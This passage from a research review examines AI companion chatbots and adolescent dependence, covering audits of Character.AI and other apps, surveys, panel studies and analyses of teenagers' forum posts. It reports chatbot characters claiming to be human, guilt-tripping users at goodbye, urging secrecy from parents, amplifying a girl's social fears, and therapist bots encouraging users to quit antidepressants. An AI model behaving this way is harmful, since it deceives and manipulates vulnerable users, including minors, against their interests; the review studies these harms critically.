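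Sexual exploitation and grooming was the largest category, with 296 replies. Another 173, or about one every 17 minutes, fell under "emotional manipulation and addiction". This category included replies in which chatbots claimed to be human, asked for more time together, expressed hurt at being apart, or encouraged users to keep secrets or distrust their parents.

When the researchers took a break, many characters sent messages urging them to return. After a supposed 14-year-old boy left a conversation with a character called Enticed Stepsister, he received notifications that "she was growing impatient". A character presented as a homework helper messaged the same boy about sharing jokes. The adult testers all felt some compulsion to continue longer than they had intended.

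Several characters also insisted that they were human. One that posed as an autism therapist claimed years of training and a university degree. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users mistake a chatbot for a human, but that users respond socially even when they know it is a chatbot. Those who do mistake it for a human might include a 12-year-old or someone in crisis.

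The examples of isolation vary in strength. The tester posing as a 14-year-old suggested secretly taking his phone to school so that he could talk to a character at lunch, and the character explained how to hide it. The homework helper agreed to pose as a school friend so that his parents would not worry. In both cases, the chatbot went along with the tester's idea. A character based on Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, introduced an idea of its own. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old mentioned that only two friends had come to her birthday party, the character suggested that they had come to mock her, and it insisted on this after she said the thought had never occurred to her.

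The count of 173 is hard to interpret. The researchers recorded the harms themselves. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped sort them into categories, but the group published no measure of how well different coders agreed. It also counted "mimicking human connection", which nearly every companion does by design, as manipulation. The group published the full transcripts but not the total number of replies from the characters, so readers would have to count the replies themselves to work out what share was harmful.

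The researchers were looking for problems, sometimes raised sensitive topics, and dropped the 24 characters whose replies were perfunctory. Both groups campaign for stricter protection of children online, and they concluded that Character.AI should admit only adults. But each character had at least 5,000 earlier interactions, so none was obscure, and others can check the examples against the transcripts. Character.AI confirmed that users had created two of the celebrity characters, modelled on Timothée Chalamet and Chappell Roan, and said it had removed them.

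### Audits from 2026

Character.AI restricted open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, so researchers can no longer repeat these tests there in the same form with openly underage accounts. Newer audits have used other methods. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika and then Character.AI with nine simulated personas in 25 scenarios. On Character.AI, it collected 1,586 pairs of messages and classified 35.7% of the replies as harmful. This rate cannot be compared with the farewell study's because the scenarios included users in high-risk states and the two studies defined harm differently.

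Harm usually came from sympathetic replies, in which the chatbot supported or mirrored a persona who intended to do something risky or held a harmful belief. The chatbot almost never expressed emotions that would signal a limit. Such a chatbot could isolate an adolescent by agreeing that nobody else understands them, even if it never asked for secrecy.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested chatbot characters playing therapists and found something similar. The characters regularly flattered the user and amplified negative feelings about doctors or medication. Two eventually supported the user in coming off antidepressants, and one of them encouraged the user to follow its advice over a doctor's. Their safeguards weakened as the conversations grew longer, which suggests that short audits can miss some of the worst behaviour.

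Companions also pressure users to stay well before they say goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users told interviewers that their companions ended every turn with another question. One companion sent its user off to school and added that it wanted to hear about his day that night. The farewell study probably would not have counted this friendly message as manipulation, but it gave him a reason to return that night. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five popular companion apps and found many "dark patterns" (designs that steer users against their own interests) and features borrowed from games.

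### Training, character or company policy

Audits show what a released product does, but rarely why. The best clue in the farewell study is Flourish's zero rate of manipulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes this as evidence that manipulation is a design choice and not an unavoidable part of AI companionship. The result does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish is only one app, and it may differ from the others in its underlying model and characters as well as its commercial aims.

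Chai has openly described selecting replies that keep users writing, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps where the audit found any. This ranking does not support the idea that engagement training alone determines how a companion app responds when users say goodbye. However, Chai's methods may have changed since 2023, and the audit does not show how its chatbot would have behaved without such selection.

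The instructions that define a character may also cause clinging behaviour. Enticed Stepsister's description presents her as so loving that she would glue the user to her ceiling. A language model that follows this description will produce clinging behaviour whether or not anyone trained it to retain users. On Character.AI, users wrote most character descriptions, although the company decided which characters to offer to minors.

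Notifications are better evidence of the company's own choices. A character's description may shape the wording, but the company decides whether to message an absent user. The homework helper's message is especially good evidence because it was unrelated to the character's advertised role.

### From a single exchange to dependence

None of these audits measured how often ordinary adolescents encounter such behaviour. As a rough estimate, a girl who has three conversations a day on Character.AI and says goodbye in one out of five would receive a manipulative reply about once a week, at the farewell study's rate of 26.5%. The actual number could be much higher for someone who prefers possessive romantic characters, or close to zero for someone who writes comedy, and it would differ between apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, and audits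 have covered only a handful.

Whether such encounters lead to dependence is also untested. The most effective farewell kept adults in the conversation for an average of 82 seconds longer than the neutral one, which is not a sign of dependence. Such a farewell might matter more to a tired 14-year-old who hears it every night from a character she loves. De Freitas and his colleagues list adolescents, repeated exposure and lasting psychological harm among the topics that still need study.

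## Surveys of adolescents and studies that follow people over time

Audits can show how a companion app treats a user, but not how many adolescents use one or how they fare over the following year. Researchers can use surveys to count users and ask about their problems. Studies that follow the same adolescents over time can help to show whether loneliness and distress come before or after dependence on a chatbot.

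### How many adolescents use chatbots

*How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), by McClain, Anderson and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between September 25 and October 9, 2025. It asked whether they had "ever used AI chatbots" for each of several purposes. The question covered chatbots of every kind, so a teenager who confides in ChatGPT and one who confides in a character on Character.AI would both count as getting emotional support. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Virginia legislature, draws on Pew's figures for how often teenagers use chatbots. Scientific American noted that Black and Hispanic teenagers were slightly more likely than white teenagers to use them every day.

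Common Sense Media asked 1,060 teenagers specifically about companions in its 2025 survey. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) gives the most quoted result, the share who had used an AI companion at least once. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also cites the share who used one at least a few times a month.

The newest survey includes younger children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) covers 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. More than a third of the 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

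| What the researchers counted | Ages | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI chatbot or companion | 9–12 | Nearly half | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| Ever used any AI chatbot | 13–17 | 64% | Pew, cited by JCOTS |
| Use chatbots almost daily | 13–17 | 28% | Pew, cited by JCOTS |
| Ever used a chatbot for fun or entertainment | 13–17 | 47% | Pew Research Center |
| Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 13–17 | 16% | Pew Research Center |
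| Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 13–17 | 12% | Pew Research Center |
| Ever used an AI companion | 13–17 | 72% | Common Sense Media, cited by The Star |
| Use a companion at least a few times a month | 13–17 | More than half | Common Sense Media, cited by Zhang and colleagues |
| Used a companion for emotional or mental health support | 13–17 | 12% | *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* |
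| Use generative AI for emotional support or mental health guidance | Adolescents | Nearly one in five | Nagata and colleagues, with co-authors from the research organization RAND |

### Why the figures differ

Common Sense Media found that 72% of teenagers had used a companion, while Pew found that 64% had used any chatbot. A companion is a kind of chatbot, so these figures cannot both be right if the surveys used the words in the same way. Pew's margin of error of 3.3 points is too small to explain the eight-point gap. Growth over time does not explain it either, because Common Sense Media asked its question earlier in 2025 than Pew did.

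The difference is most likely due to wording. A teenager asked about "AI companions" may think of any chatbot, including ChatGPT, while one asked about "AI chatbots" may not think of a fictional character on Character.AI. The 72% figure is therefore poor evidence that most American teenagers have used an app like Replika.

"Ever used" also includes both a teenager who tried a companion once and one who talks to a companion for three hours a night. Only the questions about daily or monthly use distinguish between them, and those questions do not measure how long each session lasts.

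Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reports that four out of five teenagers use chatbots for those two purposes. That figure is more likely to be the share who use chatbots at all than the share who seek emotional support from them. As a measure of emotional support, it would be more than six times Pew's figure. If nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 and four fifths of those aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, then about two thirds of the whole group do, which matches the headline of a second report, Chatterjee (2026), *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*.

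Pew's figure for emotional support may be too low because Ipsos, which collected the data, recruited the teenagers through their parents. Only 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. A teenager who hides chatbot use from a parent might also hide it in a survey that came through that parent.

Adults also seek emotional support from chatbots. One in five American adults under 30 do so, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). JCOTS notes that in Britain, about a third of respondents to a UK AI Security Institute survey had used chatbots for emotional support within the past year. These surveys differ in date and wording from the surveys of teenagers, so they do not show that adults rely on chatbots more than adolescents do.

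Pew's results imply that out of 1,000 American teenagers, about 280 use chatbots almost daily and about 120 have ever used one for emotional support. Some of those 120 will have asked for advice only once. If dependence develops only among people who use chatbots for emotional support, it must be rarer than such use, but none of these surveys measured dependence.

### What adolescents get from chatbots

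Teenagers mostly report using chatbots for practical help and entertainment. In Pew's survey, 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork, and almost as many had used one for fun. Far fewer had used one for companionship or support.

Emotional uses seem more prominent in the newer data. Chatterjee reports that most young people said they use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. This may still be consistent with Pew's 12%, because a boy who starts a role-play to take his mind off an exam is using a chatbot when he is stressed, but he might not describe that as getting emotional support.

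One in five surveyed American teenagers spent at least as much time with an AI companion as with real friends. This is the closest available measure of how many adolescents prefer chatbots to people, but time is an imperfect guide to preference. A teenager whose friends live far away may spend every evening with a chatbot and still prefer those friends. Another may have a busy social life but tell secrets only to a chatbot.

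### Links between problematic use and distress

Nagata and colleagues cite studies that link problematic AI use in adolescents to loneliness, insecure attachment (a lasting expectation that other people will be unreliable or rejecting), poor sleep, depression, anxiety, and difficulties with friends and schoolwork. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who reported more emotional abuse and anxiety also tended to be more emotionally dependent on AI. The study did not record how much they used AI in general or whether it impaired their lives, so it links hardship to longing for a chatbot without showing a link to harm from using one.

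The correlations tend to be small or moderate. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a study of medical students, found that dependence on AI correlated with stress (0.28), depression (0.32) and anxiety (0.34). Squaring the anxiety correlation shows that dependence accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in students' anxiety rankings.

Studies of companion users suggest that the amount of use matters less than loss of control. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use itself did not directly predict loneliness. The direct predictors included problematic use, the size of a person's social network and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood).

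Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults recruited from Chinese online communities of companion users. People who found their companion more humanlike scored higher on problematic dependence (standardized coefficient 0.39), as did people who felt that it met their psychological needs (0.32). But the dependence questionnaire covered feeling understood by the AI, and the human-likeness questionnaire also covered understanding, so part of the link between human-likeness and dependence may come from this overlap.

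The purpose of use also matters. Nagata and colleagues describe a study in which young adults who used AI for social and emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning and exploration had less of both and were less lonely. In a survey that measures only total AI use, these opposite patterns could nearly cancel out.

The quality of this research is modest. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) graded 22 empirical studies of conversational AI by the strength of their evidence, placing 16 in a lower category and six in a moderate one. Yan graded them alone, so another reviewer might have graded some differently. The main problem is still that surveys taken at a single time cannot show whether loneliness or dependence came first.

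### How a cross-lagged panel model works

Researchers who have questioned the same people twice often use a cross-lagged panel model. Let D₁ and D₂ be a student's dependence on AI at the first and second surveys, and let M₁ and M₂ be the student's distress. The model consists of two equations:

D₂ = aD₁ + bM₁ + error

M₂ = cM₁ + dD₁ + error

The coefficients a and c measure how far dependence and distress persist. The cross-lagged coefficients, b and d, measure whether each predicts a later change in the other. A positive b means that distressed students later become more dependent than their earlier dependence would predict, and a positive d means that dependent students later become more distressed than their earlier distress would predict.

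Researchers usually standardize the scores, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. In this invented example, a = 0.5, b = 0.1, c = 0.6 and d = 0.02. Ana starts out very distressed but no more dependent than average, and Ben starts out very dependent but no more distressed than average.

| Student | Dependence at first | Distress at first | Predicted dependence later | Predicted distress later |
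|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 2 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 1.20 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.00 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 |

Ana's distress raises her predicted dependence by 0.20, while Ben's dependence raises his predicted distress by 0.04. With these numbers, distress would predict later dependence better than dependence would predict later distress.

Including the earlier scores rules out some false explanations. If Ana had already been dependent at the first survey, the term aD₁ would account for much of her later dependence in the model, so her distress would not account for all of it.

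### What the model cannot rule out

A third factor can still produce a cross-lagged effect. Suppose each point of family conflict immediately adds one point to students' distress and, as they withdraw from their families, adds 0.3 points to their dependence by the next survey some months later. Distress itself has no effect on dependence. If conflict accounts for half of the variation in distress, the model will still estimate that each point of distress adds 0.15 points of dependence (0.3 × 0.5). Researchers can adjust for family conflict if they measured it, but not for causes they did not think of.

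A related problem is that some students are more anxious and more drawn to screens than others throughout their teens. The basic model mixes these lasting differences with changes within one person, but a parent mostly wants to know whether a child will get worse after using a chatbot more. A version with "random intercepts" separates the two by giving each person their own baseline, but it normally needs at least three surveys.

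The timing of the surveys also affects what researchers can detect. If a chatbot makes a student miserable for a week after each binge, two surveys six months apart may miss the effect. A slow effect on social skills might take years to appear.

### The panel of Chinese adolescents

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the main panel study of adolescents. It began with 5,057 Chinese students in the spring semester of 2022, and the analysis covers the 3,843 who took part again that autumn. Their average age was 13. They filled in paper questionnaires at school, including standard measures of depression and anxiety.

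The researchers measured dependence with five statements, such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". Students answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and anyone with an average above 2 counted as dependent. This cutoff is low, since a student who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would average 2.2 and count as dependent. The often-quoted rise in dependence from 17% to 24% between the two surveys depends on this cutoff. The answers to individual statements are clearer. At the second survey, about 14% of students reported that AI was harming their studies and relationships, and about 20% reported losing control over their use.

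Depression at the first survey predicted dependence at the second (standardized coefficient 0.104), as did anxiety (0.078). Dependence at the first survey did not significantly predict depression or anxiety at the second (0.018 for both). Huang and colleagues concluded that distress leads to dependence rather than the reverse, and that excessive panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now.

The effect of distress is small. If two students have the same dependence score in spring but one is a standard deviation more depressed, the model predicts that their dependence scores will differ by about 0.07 points on the four-point scale by autumn. The estimate for the reverse effect, of dependence on distress, is fairly precise. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.05, which is evidence against a large average effect.

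Huang and colleagues also asked why the students used AI. Depressed students later became more likely to use it to escape their problems or to avoid being alone, and students with these motives later became more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or information did not lead to dependence. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* likewise identifies escape and social motives as central to AI dependence. In the Chinese panel, however, the indirect effects were tiny. The effect of depression on dependence through escape was 0.008 (0.072 × 0.115), less than a tenth of depression's overall effect, most of which remains unexplained.

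The study's greatest weakness as evidence about companion chatbots is its broad definition of AI. Students read a definition that included voice assistants such as Siri, service robots and chatbots, and the researchers deliberately assessed all of these together. Few 13-year-olds in 2022 had a companion chatbot that could sustain a long, personal conversation. The definition printed in the paper also includes ChatGPT and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, neither of which was publicly available in spring 2022, so either the wording or the dates cannot be quite right. The finding that dependence on AI in this broad sense did not worsen depression is weak evidence about children who spend every night talking to a romantic chatbot character.

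Few newer studies have followed adolescents over time. When Nagata and colleagues reviewed the research in September 2026, they called longitudinal evidence on this age group especially limited and discussed only the Chinese study in detail.

A newer study, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, surveyed its participants three times. Students who depended more on AI avoided unpleasant thoughts and feelings less, which pointed towards less anxiety. The researchers had expected dependence to increase this avoidance, and the avoidance to increase anxiety. The dependence scale included feeling insecure without AI and wanting its reassurance about one's work, so it may have identified students busy with assignments rather than students attached to a companion.

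### A year of social chatbot use among adults

The longest and most frequent series of surveys is of adults. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed people for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the sample was 2,149 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, with an average age of 40. The researchers surveyed them up to four times, four months apart, and 979 people completed every survey. At any one time, 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation, companionship or advice about life decisions.

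The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes, more isolated people later used chatbots more | Yes, heavier users later felt more isolated |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes, less connected people later used chatbots more | No significant effect |

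Both measures support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the single question supports the idea that chatbots make people lonelier. One possible reason, as Folk and Dunn point out, is that the broader measure is more stable. A person's circle of friends changes slowly, whereas a feeling of isolation can change within weeks, so the single question may register an effect that the broader measure misses. But an answer to one question is more easily affected by chance or a passing mood. The researchers described their analyses as exploratory and urged caution.

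They also recorded major life events. A breakup tended to reduce people's sense of connection over the next four months but did not lead to more chatbot use. This counts somewhat against the idea that people turn to chatbots mainly after a sudden loss, although presumably only a minority of participants went through a breakup during the study.

Diel and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of AI use and loneliness by Dong, Xie and Gong, which examined the direction of the effect and the influence of age and of whether the AI has a physical body. It covered AI technologies in general, so its results are not specific to chatbots on a phone. Combining correlations from many studies gives a more precise estimate of how closely AI use and loneliness are related, but it cannot show which causes the other if the original studies could not.

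### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a companion product, between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The median age at the start was 27, so many participants were not much older than adolescents.

About three quarters of those who returned a year later (331 of 439) were still using chatbots. People who had made chatbots a larger part of daily life at the start later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had done so before. Heavy use may therefore lead to use for companionship over time. But people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to still be using chatbots a year later. One would expect them to be more likely if companionship usually led to dependence.

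The paper's evidence that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction" is weaker than this wording, from its subtitle, suggests. Intensity of use at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later (a coefficient of −0.03, not statistically significant). The only significant link was indirect. Heavy users at the first survey tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy users at the later survey tended to have lower wellbeing in that same survey. Because this second step compares use and wellbeing at a single point in time, unhappiness could just as well have caused the use. The indirect effect was also only −0.03, which makes the total about 0.06 standard deviations of lower wellbeing for each standard deviation of heavier use.

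The explanation that chatbots displace human company has the same weakness. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. But Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen since the participants started using Character.AI. Participants with few friends may already have spent little time with people before they used the app.

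Nearly 63% of participants did not return, which adds further doubt. This was mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. People with lower wellbeing were more likely to return, and the most intensive users were less likely to. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, but the adjustments depend on assumptions about the people who did not return.

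### Which comes first

The idea that troubled people seek out chatbots has better support. Distress predicted later dependence among the Chinese adolescents, and both loneliness measures used by Folk and Dunn predicted later use among adults. Nagata and colleagues reach the same judgment about the wider literature. This idea would also explain why heavy users were worse off in the trial by Fang and colleagues, even though the version of the chatbot they received made no significant difference.

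One of two measures in the adult panel supports the idea that chatbots make people worse off, and evidence from Character.AI users supports it indirectly. The Chinese study is weak evidence against it, because so little of the AI in that study resembled a modern companion. It is still unclear whether companion apps make adolescents who use them worse off.

Both ideas could be true. A lonely boy might turn to a companion, see his friends less because of it, grow lonelier and turn to it more. The cross-lagged coefficients can be used to estimate how strong this cycle would be on average. In the Chinese panel, one standard deviation of extra depression was followed by 0.104 standard deviations of extra dependence, and that amount of dependence would be followed by about 0.002 standard deviations of extra depression (0.104 × 0.018). An effect this small would die out at once, so the study gives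 no sign of such a cycle for the average student, though a few students could still be caught in one.

Even if distress always came before chatbot use, that would not show that the chatbots are harmless. Companion apps would be attracting a disproportionate number of adolescents who are already anxious, depressed or alone, and what the chatbot says to them could help or harm them.

### Which product, and how the company trained it

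These studies provide almost no evidence on whether training for retention causes dependence. The Chinese panel combined all kinds of AI, and the adult panel covered social uses of chatbots in general. A person who used ChatGPT for advice and a person with a partner on Replika could therefore receive the same score. Liu, Shih and colleagues recorded which app each participant used most, and the Chinese apps Xingye, Zhumengdao and Maoxiang ranked ahead of Replika and Character.AI. But they surveyed only adults, and only once.

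Companies change their models without telling users, so knowing which product a participant used is not enough to establish how the chatbot behaved. Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether Character.AI had altered its models or moderation between their two surveys, or what effect any change had. A participant might have talked to a restrained chatbot one month and a clingy one the next, with the same name and picture.

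JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that little evidence connects particular design features with emotional harm across populations. Companies have some of the missing information. They know which version of a chatbot each user talked to, which signals they trained it on and how long the user stayed. Researchers who measure loneliness and depression usually know only that someone used a chatbot.

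## What young users say about their own dependence

Adolescents who write about their own chatbot use often describe how the habit grew, what they gave up for it and which product they used, details that can't be learned from a questionnaire score. The most detailed collections of these accounts come from a research group at Drexel University.

### 318 posts about Character.AI

Namvarpour and colleagues presented their first study at CHI 2026, a major conference on human-computer interaction. They searched Reddit's Character.AI forum, which has more than 2.5 million members, for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach", "unhealthy" or "quit". After they removed duplicates and posts that had been deleted, 5,535 remained. A language model picked out 497 whose writers seemed to be 13 to 17 years old, and the researchers checked these by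 hand and kept 318. These came from 291 accounts, nearly all of which contributed one post.

One researcher then coded every post, discussing difficult decisions with the team. For signs of addiction, the codes followed Griffiths's six components.

| Component | What the posts described (number of posts) |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at their own use (60), putting Character.AI before everything else (40), worry about their use (27), shame (18), abandoned hobbies (16), concern from family or friends (10) |
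| Salience | Attachment to characters (43), obsessive use (30), characters filling a gap left by people (25), lost relationships (24), treating a character as a real companion or partner (22) |
| Withdrawal | Distress or frustration at updates (22), trying similar sites (6), thinking about the app after quitting (5) |
| Tolerance | Casual use that became serious (13), needing more time or deeper involvement (5) |
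| Relapse | Quitting and coming back (15) |
| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better (13) |

The counts add up to more than 318 because some posts received several codes. Namvarpour and colleagues do not report how many posts showed all six components, so we cannot tell from the table how many of these teenagers would count as addicted under the model.

Some of the coding applies the labels too readily. The team counts frustration at an update as withdrawal, although players of any video game complain about updates. It also counts casual use that grew as tolerance, although most new hobbies start that way. Mood modification, however, looks rarer than it was, because the team separately recorded 39 posts in which teenagers used Character.AI to cope with distress. The most convincing evidence is in the posts about neglected responsibilities and failed attempts to stop. One 15-year-old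 kept reinstalling the app shortly after deleting it. Another teenager used it during breaks and lunch and had skipped classes for it.

### How use began, what it replaced and what ended it

Fewer than a third of the posts gave a reason for starting. Those that did mostly mentioned coping with distress, loneliness or a need for mental health support (76 mentions), and much less often creativity or boredom (18). The team searched for posts about dependence, so these counts do not show why teenagers in general open the app. They do fit the link between escape and later dependence in the Chinese panel study.

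The teenagers described losing sleep, meals, schoolwork and friends. One stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to the app. Another recorded 89 hours of screen time in a week. Several had given up drawing or writing stories, which suggests that role-play can displace the hobbies it resembles. It had the opposite effect on others, including one teenager who was drawing a manga based on a role-play.

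In 40 posts, teenagers described realizing that the app was doing harm, often when they imagined looking back on their teens and remembering little else. In 36, they asked how to quit, which suggests they wanted to stop but doesn't show that they did. Eighteen credited new friends, a relationship or a busier life. One girl saw no reason to role-play with a chatbot once she had a boyfriend. Another 17 lost interest because stricter filters made the characters dull, and one gave up when the filters began blocking hugs.

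These routes out of heavy use suggest that for some teenagers the chatbot met a need that other people could also meet. But some of these teenagers may already have been recovering from depression, which could have made it easier both to make friends and to stop using the app. People who quit and later relapsed may also never have posted an update.

### A larger collection of accounts

The group's second study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026), covers many more forums. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords and a language model to find those probably written by teenagers. The model then extracted 17,053 word-for-word quotations from 3,930 of these posts. Software sorted similar quotations into topics, and two researchers interpreted the topics and arranged 53 of them into seven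 overlapping groups.

| Thematic group | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, stigma, trouble at school and loss of control | 1,730 | A student kept choosing the chatbot over revision just before exams |
| A source of support that is always available | 1,553 | A user got help without waiting for permission or an appointment |
| Dependence that affects relationships, wellbeing and the sense of reality | 844 | A user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down |
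| Characters that impose sexual or gendered roles | 801 | A character set up as a parent kept turning the relationship sexual |
| Role-play that affects identity, memory and emotions | 664 | A user found it easier to describe panic through a scene than to tell someone |
| Company decisions and technical failures that affect attached users | 584 | A user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable |
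| Adolescents' particular vulnerability, and their reactions to restrictions | 401 | A minor lost access to an app that had helped with mental health |

Many of the benefits came from trying things that are hard to try in front of other people. One user tested different pronouns in a chat and realized that their assigned gender did not fit. Another practised romantic conversations with a character and then told his crush how he felt about him. Both users applied what they had learned in the chats to the rest of their lives instead of withdrawing from other people.

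The same ease also set expectations that one user found real people struggled to meet. Some accounts describe effects that dependence questionnaires would miss. One user sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in life or in a chat. Others noticed their personalities shifting, more than they liked, towards those of the characters they played.

The group sizes do not show how common these experiences are. The researchers' search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and they told the model to look especially for quotations about dependence. The software also left 38% of the quotations without a topic.

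### Knowing that the chatbot is artificial

One user in the second Drexel study felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it was not real. In the first study, a teenager who had deleted the app felt that they had abandoned their characters. Another felt anxious when away from a character, but felt bad when talking to it because it was fake. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that knowing the chatbot was artificial did not prevent users from feeling guilt, obligation, grief or distress.

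The accounts support this conclusion for some users. They cannot show whether such awareness makes these feelings weaker or rarer, because nobody compared these users with similar ones who believed the chatbot was conscious. Most teenagers already have some of this awareness. In Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 77% of the 13- to 18-year-olds studied rejected the idea that AI companions can feel, although 56% believed that they can think or understand. A reminder that the character is artificial would therefore tell many dependent teenagers little they don't already know.

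### The features and circumstances users name

Users in the second Drexel study described characters that became upset when users said they would be away for a while, which the farewell audit also recorded in several apps. In the first study, a teenager said it was hard to leave because there was always more to create. That complaint is about role-play itself, so it would remain even if a company removed every pleading reply.

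Some users said they valued a companion that remembered them. Others had to keep reminding a character of their shared history, or copy old chats into a new account to preserve it, which may have made them more invested. Users also recognized a companion by its wording, emojis and punctuation, so an update that changed these could seem to replace the companion even when its name and chat history stayed the same.

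Neither the first study's codes nor the second study's seven groups include notifications, which the audits found to be very persistent. Notifications may still matter, because people can reliably report what a character wrote to them but may not notice what prompted them to open the app.

Teenagers in the first study often described severe personal circumstances, including depression, ADHD, a breakup, dropping out of school and parents who seemed to dislike them. Some created characters to act as the father or mother they lacked. This fits the link between emotional abuse and dependence reported in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*. For these teenagers, losing the chatbot could mean losing their main source of comfort, even if it was a poor substitute.

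### Who posts and who does not

The first study cannot support a finding about teenagers in general, because a search for "addict" and "quit" will mostly find people who are worried. The headline of Drexel University's announcement, *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, nevertheless reads as one. The researchers also could not verify anyone's age. In the second study, the language model treated mentions of parents, teachers and exams as evidence that the writer was a teenager, but an 18-year-old could easily mention all three.

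The main limitation is that the studies can't show how common dependence is, because they don't have a total number of users. If 300 teenagers describe dependence, they could be 300 out of 3,000 users or out of three million. The number of posts could overstate the number of dependent users, because some posters exaggerate and teenagers use "addicted" casually, or severely understate it, because most people never write about their problems in public.

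Posts from general forums for teenagers give a more balanced picture. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,489 posts about AI companions written on two such forums between January 2023 and July 2026. They did not search for words about dependence and kept posts that merely named a companion app.

| Subject | Share of teenagers' posts |
|---|---|
| Emotional support or company as a benefit | 27% |
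| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% |
| Entertainment or creativity as a benefit | 12% |
| Chatbot use replacing contact with people | 9% |

Teenagers mentioned dependence more than any other risk, so the problem extends beyond a forum for Character.AI enthusiasts. Overall, though, more posts mentioned a benefit (40%) than a risk (31%). The 19% is a share of posts, not of teenagers, and it combines fondness for a chatbot with compulsive use. Some of those posts are extreme. One user reported a session of about 40 hours over two days without sleep or food, and another asked during an outage how to hold back suicidal thoughts.

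Berkane and colleagues also examined 139 posts from parenting forums. Attachment or dependence came up in 16% of them, and one parent described catching children on Character.AI when they were supposed to be asleep. The posts show that some parents notice the same problem, but they do not confirm any teenager's account because the families were different. Parents rarely mentioned emotional support as a benefit (5%), perhaps because they see little of what happens when a child confides in a chatbot.

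*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* examined discussions among 4,172 users of Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform, and found that half of the most engaged were aged 13 to 17. Most had created their own characters, and they used them for jokes and stories as well as for comfort. The paper warns that researchers can mistake playful trolling for distress. Researchers could also miss real distress, because users are unlikely to report on a company's own server that its product has ruined their sleep.

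Interviews let researchers ask follow-up questions and check ages. In *Exploring AI Companions Together*, Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026) had 11 American families with a child aged 13 to 15 try Character.AI for four weeks, first together and then with the teenager alone. They interviewed the families at the end. Only one of the teenagers had used a companion before. The teenagers teased the characters, tried to trick them and soon noticed how repetitive they were. Several found the app less fun when they used it alone. One girl enjoyed "roasting" the characters because they have no feelings.

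The families' experience is evidence that a few weeks on Character.AI does not always lead to attachment. It is weak evidence about teenagers at risk, because the teenagers in this study had an involved parent, daily check-ins and researchers on call. They also spoke mostly with a parent present, which would discourage some from admitting to an attachment. Both these accounts and the Drexel posts can be accurate, since Gupta and colleagues studied beginners and the posts came largely from people already in trouble.

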